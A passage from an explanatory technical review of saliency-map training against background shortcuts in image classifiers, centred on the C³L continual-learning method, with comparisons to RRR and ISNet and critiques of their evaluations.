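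If a wing feature contributes 3 to the airplane score and a sky feature contributes −1, the score is 2. The map assigns (3/2) × 2 = 3 to the wing and (−1/2) × 2 = −1 to the sky, so it correctly shows the sky as evidence against an airplane.

Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone does not make a map unique or meaningful. Their counterexample divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example above, the wing would get 1.5 and the sky 0.5. The scores still add up to 2, but the sky now appears to support the answer "airplane".

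The division also fails when the denominator is zero. A common remedy, the ε-rule, moves the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant with the same sign. The constant absorbs some relevance, so relevance is only approximately conserved. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to images of tissue, uses a constant of 1 in the classification layer. With a denominator of 2, the layer would pass on only two thirds of the relevance. Elisha and colleagues use a constant of one millionth for their ResNet-18, which would lose almost no relevance with the same denominator. For transformers, they use a related method called AttnLRP.

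### C³L, step by step

C³L gets its main targets from outside the network. Elisha and colleagues first ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for visual attributes of each class, such as "curved beak". They leave out the prompts about what usually appears around the object. They also discard attributes that are visible in fewer than 15% of a class's images or that overlap too little with the object.

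Next, SAM 3, a model that outlines the parts of an image matching a phrase, searches every stored image for these attributes. The concept mask $M$ is the union of the regions it finds with enough confidence. Everything else counts as background, including any part of the object that the language model did not list.

During training, C³L computes an LRP map $S$ for each stored image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The concept loss compares the map with the mask by binary cross-entropy, after setting the map to zero outside the mask. Pixels outside then contribute nothing, and up to a constant factor the loss becomes

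$$L_{concept} = -\sum_{i\in M}\log S_i$$

A concept pixel with brightness 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one with brightness 0.9 adds 0.11. Training therefore pushes every listed part towards the brightness of the brightest spot on the map.

A further term keeps the pattern of the background stable. It uses the map $S^{ref}$ that the network produced when the image entered the buffer, and compares the background parts of the old and new maps by cosine similarity:

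$$L_{stab} = 1 - \frac{\langle S_{bg},\,S^{ref}_{bg}\rangle}{\lVert S_{bg}\rVert\,\lVert S^{ref}_{bg}\rVert}$$

If the saliency of two background regions falls from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is zero because their ratio has not changed. If the regions swap values instead, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty therefore allows the network to use the background less but discourages it from using a different part of the background.

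This term brings back a target that the model made itself. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that background cues already present at that point are "attenuated rather than fully removed". They avoid suppressing the background outright because the attribute lists may miss useful features and the surroundings may give a pretrained network helpful context. They chose the strengths of the two terms by performance on validation images, which Ross and colleagues advise against when those images may share the shortcut.

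### Crowding out the background

Elisha and colleagues expect the concept loss to reduce the background's influence without penalising it. If the relevances add up to the score $s_y$ of the correct class, and $\rho$ is the share that falls on the concept regions, then

$$\sum_{i\in bg} R_i \approx s_y\,(1-\rho)$$

If the concept receives more relevance, less is left for the background, unless the score also grows. This effect, called crowding-out, is a hypothesis because relevance is only approximately conserved and can be negative, and the loss acts on rescaled maps.

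The rescaling leaves a serious gap in the argument. A map that is fully bright on the beak, the wings and nearly all of the sky has a concept loss of zero if a single background pixel is dark. The loss alone therefore does not train the network to darken the sky.

To test the hypothesis, Elisha and colleagues followed the test images of the first CUB task through all ten tasks. The concept regions' share of the score rose from 0.52 to 0.72, while the background's fell from 0.46 to 0.28. The rise is a real finding, since nothing forced it on images outside the buffer. But the two shares add up to about one at every stage, so a rise in one requires a fall in the other, and the background's relevance could have grown even as its share fell. If the score had doubled from 10 to 20, for example, the background's relevance would have risen from 4.6 to 5.6. They report only the shares and give no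 matching figures for a network trained without C³L.

Total relevance can also be small when strong cues cancel out. If the sky contributed 5 and the grass −5, the background's total relevance would be zero, although replacing either could change the answer.

### Accuracy on birds

On CUB, divided into ten tasks of 20 species, C³L was well ahead of RRR. The networks in this comparison were ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, and the replay methods stored 1,000 images:

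| | Average accuracy (%) | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 64.3 | 14.3 |
| RRR | 72.2 | 9.1 |
| RRR with LRP maps | 73.3 | 8.4 |
| C³L | 79.7 | 5.3 |
| C³L, concept loss on all training images | 83.9 | 4.8 |
| Training on all tasks together | 83.0 | – |

Giving RRR the same kind of saliency map as C³L added only one percentage point, so the choice of saliency method explains little of the difference between them. The pattern was the same with a pretrained transformer, where RRR scored 76.9%, RRR with AttnLRP 78.1% and C³L 83.7%.

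Removing parts of C³L from the transformer had these effects on accuracy:

| | ImageNet-R (%) | CUB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C³L | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Without the background term | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Without the concept loss | 77.1 | 73.7 |
| Without either | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| With the network's own old maps as targets | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| Without stored images | 79.8 | 80.9 |

Elisha and colleagues criticise RRR for holding the network to its own old maps. The closest test of this objection is the row that uses the network's own maps as targets. Outside targets raised accuracy by 2.4 and 3.6 points, but the two versions also treat the background differently, and higher accuracy need not mean fewer shortcuts. The results for the background term fit the objection less well. This term also holds the network to its own old map, yet removing it lowered accuracy by about four points on ImageNet-R and five on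 CUB. Perhaps any term that keeps the network's internal responses steady reduces forgetting, whatever the network is responding to.

The version without stored images penalises background relevance directly. It also lacks replay, so the table doesn't show whether suppressing background relevance would work better than stabilising it.

### Knowledge from outside models

C³L has information that its competitors lack, since SAM 3 and the language model locate the parts of each bird. When the concept loss covered every training image, C³L with ResNet-18 outperformed a network trained on all tasks together without the masks. Joint training is usually an upper limit for continual learners, so the masks must help considerably.

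In one of two controls, Elisha and colleagues had SAM 3 outline the whole object instead of its listed parts. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, averaged over all stages of training, fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. They conclude that the gain comes from the concepts and not merely from having SAM 3. With whole-object outlines, C³L did no better than MOS with replay, the best competing method, which reached 81.6%. C³L's lead on that dataset therefore seems to depend on knowing which parts distinguish the classes, and that knowledge comes from the language model.

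The other control replaced both outside models with the part outlines supplied with the PartImageNet dataset. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 58.8% with these outlines and 59.1% with the automatic masks, compared with 51.3% for RRR. SAM 3 is therefore unlikely to add information beyond the location of the parts. The comparison with RRR is still unequal because RRR had no outlines of any kind.

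A fairer test would give every method the same masks. For example, ER could use them to paste its stored objects onto new backgrounds. Elisha and colleagues reply that giving other methods the same guidance would amount to applying their own method, but pasting objects this way doesn't involve saliency maps.

### Do the maps fall on the bird?

Elisha and colleagues also measured how well the maps fit the outlines of the birds in CUB. They kept the brighter half of each map and divided the area it shares with the outline by the area the two cover together. The mean of this ratio (mIoU) for ResNet-18 was 58.8% with C³L and 52.6% with RRR. BGS and BiasPruner, which don't train on maps, scored 49.7% and 50.2%.

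C³L's training pulls its saliency maps onto parts of the bird, so the loss partly guarantees a better fit, as Elisha and colleagues acknowledge. As a sensible precaution, they scored every ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM, including C³L, which had trained on LRP maps. If anything, this should have favoured RRR, which trains on Grad-CAM maps. C³L scored slightly higher still on its own LRP maps.

The precaution rules out the possibility that C³L only learned to produce attractive LRP maps. But both methods use the same activations, and neither measurement tests whether changing the background changes the model's answer.

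### Skin tone, noise and unusual photographs

For evidence that doesn't depend on maps, Elisha and colleagues turned to the photographs of skin conditions from the BiasPruner experiments and the pictures with added noise from the BGS experiments:

| Accuracy (%) | Skin conditions | ImageNet with noise |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| BGS | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| BiasPruner | 58.1 | 48.5 |
| C³L | 60.5 | 64.2 |

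Skin tone is visible in and around the diseased patch, and noise covers the whole image, so neither cue is confined to the background. A loss that pulls relevance onto a dog's ears doesn't stop the network from detecting noise there. C³L's advantage must therefore have another source, such as better features for the listed parts. The 100 classes in the noise test also come from the ImageNet collection used to pretrain the network, so a method could do well by preserving what the network had already learned from clean photographs.

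Two other test sets are more relevant to backgrounds. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings, and ImageNet-A collects natural photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. Elisha and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on 2,500 of its images, five from each of 500 classes:

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After RRR | After C³L |
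|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-A | 8.6 | 7.9 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-18, ObjectNet | 21.9 | 21.6 | 36.9 |
| Transformer, ImageNet-A | 13.5 | 13.2 | 30.8 |
| Transformer, ObjectNet | 33.9 | 34.5 | 58.0 |

These large gains from very few images are the best evidence that C³L changes what a network relies on. They don't show how much of the change concerns backgrounds, since ObjectNet also varies the pose of the objects. Testing the same networks on the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images of ImageNet-9 would have separated the effect of background from that of pose.

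RRR is also a weak baseline here. Its loss penalizes changes to a network's saliency maps, so it doesn't push the network to improve maps that start out poor. Fine-tuning with the whole-object masks would have been a more informative comparison. Each network was also fine-tuned only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last through a sequence of tasks.

### Maps as training targets

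Training a network with a loss on its saliency maps makes those maps weaker evidence of what the network relies on. If the loss penalizes saliency on the sky, for example, training can lower it either by stopping the network from using the sky or by changing the map so that it no longer shows that use.

The second outcome can occur without deliberate deception, unlike the misleading maps that researchers trained networks to produce in experiments. Every last-layer cell in a CIFAR version of ResNet-18 can receive information from the whole image, so earlier layers could detect the sky and pass the result to the cell over the wing. A Grad-CAM map of the last layer would then be bright on the wing, but the network would still label an airplane on a runway as an automobile. An LRP map traces the evidence back to the pixels, so it is more likely to reveal that the network relies on the sky.

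The same doubt applies to Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that RRR moved more saliency peaks onto the bird, because they measured the peaks on the kind of map that RRR trains. Dembinsky and colleagues' training methods greatly improved the maps but barely improved accuracy where the shortcut failed.

Test images in which the shortcut no longer works remain independent evidence, provided that researchers don't also use them to choose settings, because changing the map cannot by itself make a network classify such images correctly. Ross and colleagues' results on digits and the ObjectNet results are therefore stronger evidence than the overlap scores.

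### Shapes in the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, tested map training in this way outside continual learning. Their method, ISNet, requires an outline of the object in every training image. It penalises the size of any LRP relevance outside that outline, positive or negative, so it acts on the background directly, unlike C³L. After training, the network needs neither outlines nor maps.

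They placed a square, triangle or circle in the background of photographs of three dog breeds, so that the shape revealed the breed. They then tested each network on photographs with the matching shape, with no shape, and with a shape that pointed to the wrong breed. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the breeds:

| | Matching shape | No shape | Misleading shape |
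|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| GAIN, which trains Grad-CAM maps | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| Cutting out the dog, then classifying it | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

The ordinary network classified 192 of the 201 photographs correctly when they had the matching shape, but only 10 when they had a misleading one. ISNet's score hardly changed between the two. Without a shape, ISNet did about as well as an ordinary network trained without the shapes (0.556).

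GAIN also trains its maps, but it followed the shapes almost as closely as the ordinary network did. One possible reason is that information passes between cells. GAIN did reduce the problem on photographs of faces, where it scored 0.633 with misleading shapes, compared with 0.398 for the ordinary network and 0.807 for ISNet. Whether a method works can therefore depend on which map it trains, and Grad-CAM, the map that RRR stores, seems a risky choice.

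Bassi and colleagues also include the kind of control missing for C³L. The network that cuts out the dog before classifying it also has outlines, so ISNet's advantage over it can't come from the outlines alone. In a chest X-ray dataset where images of different diseases came from different hospitals, ISNet scored 0.773 on images from outside hospitals, compared with 0.645 for a network that cut out the lungs first and 0.546 for an ordinary network. For tuberculosis, the ordinary network did slightly better than ISNet on X-rays from the same sources as the training images (more than 0.985 compared with 0.974), so a standard test would have ranked it higher, but ISNet did much better on X-rays from outside sources (0.738 compared with 0.566).

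ISNet suits X-rays because nothing outside the lungs should affect the diagnosis. It would be too strict for a class that people recognise partly by its surroundings, and it cannot remove a shortcut that lies on the object.

The same three tests would work for continual learners. Researchers could put a triangle behind one class in the first task and behind a different class in the second, then compare ER with and without RRR on first-task images with the triangle, no shape, or a misleading shape. If Elisha and colleagues are right about stored maps, the network trained with RRR should keep relying on the triangle after the network trained with ER alone has begun to unlearn that shortcut.
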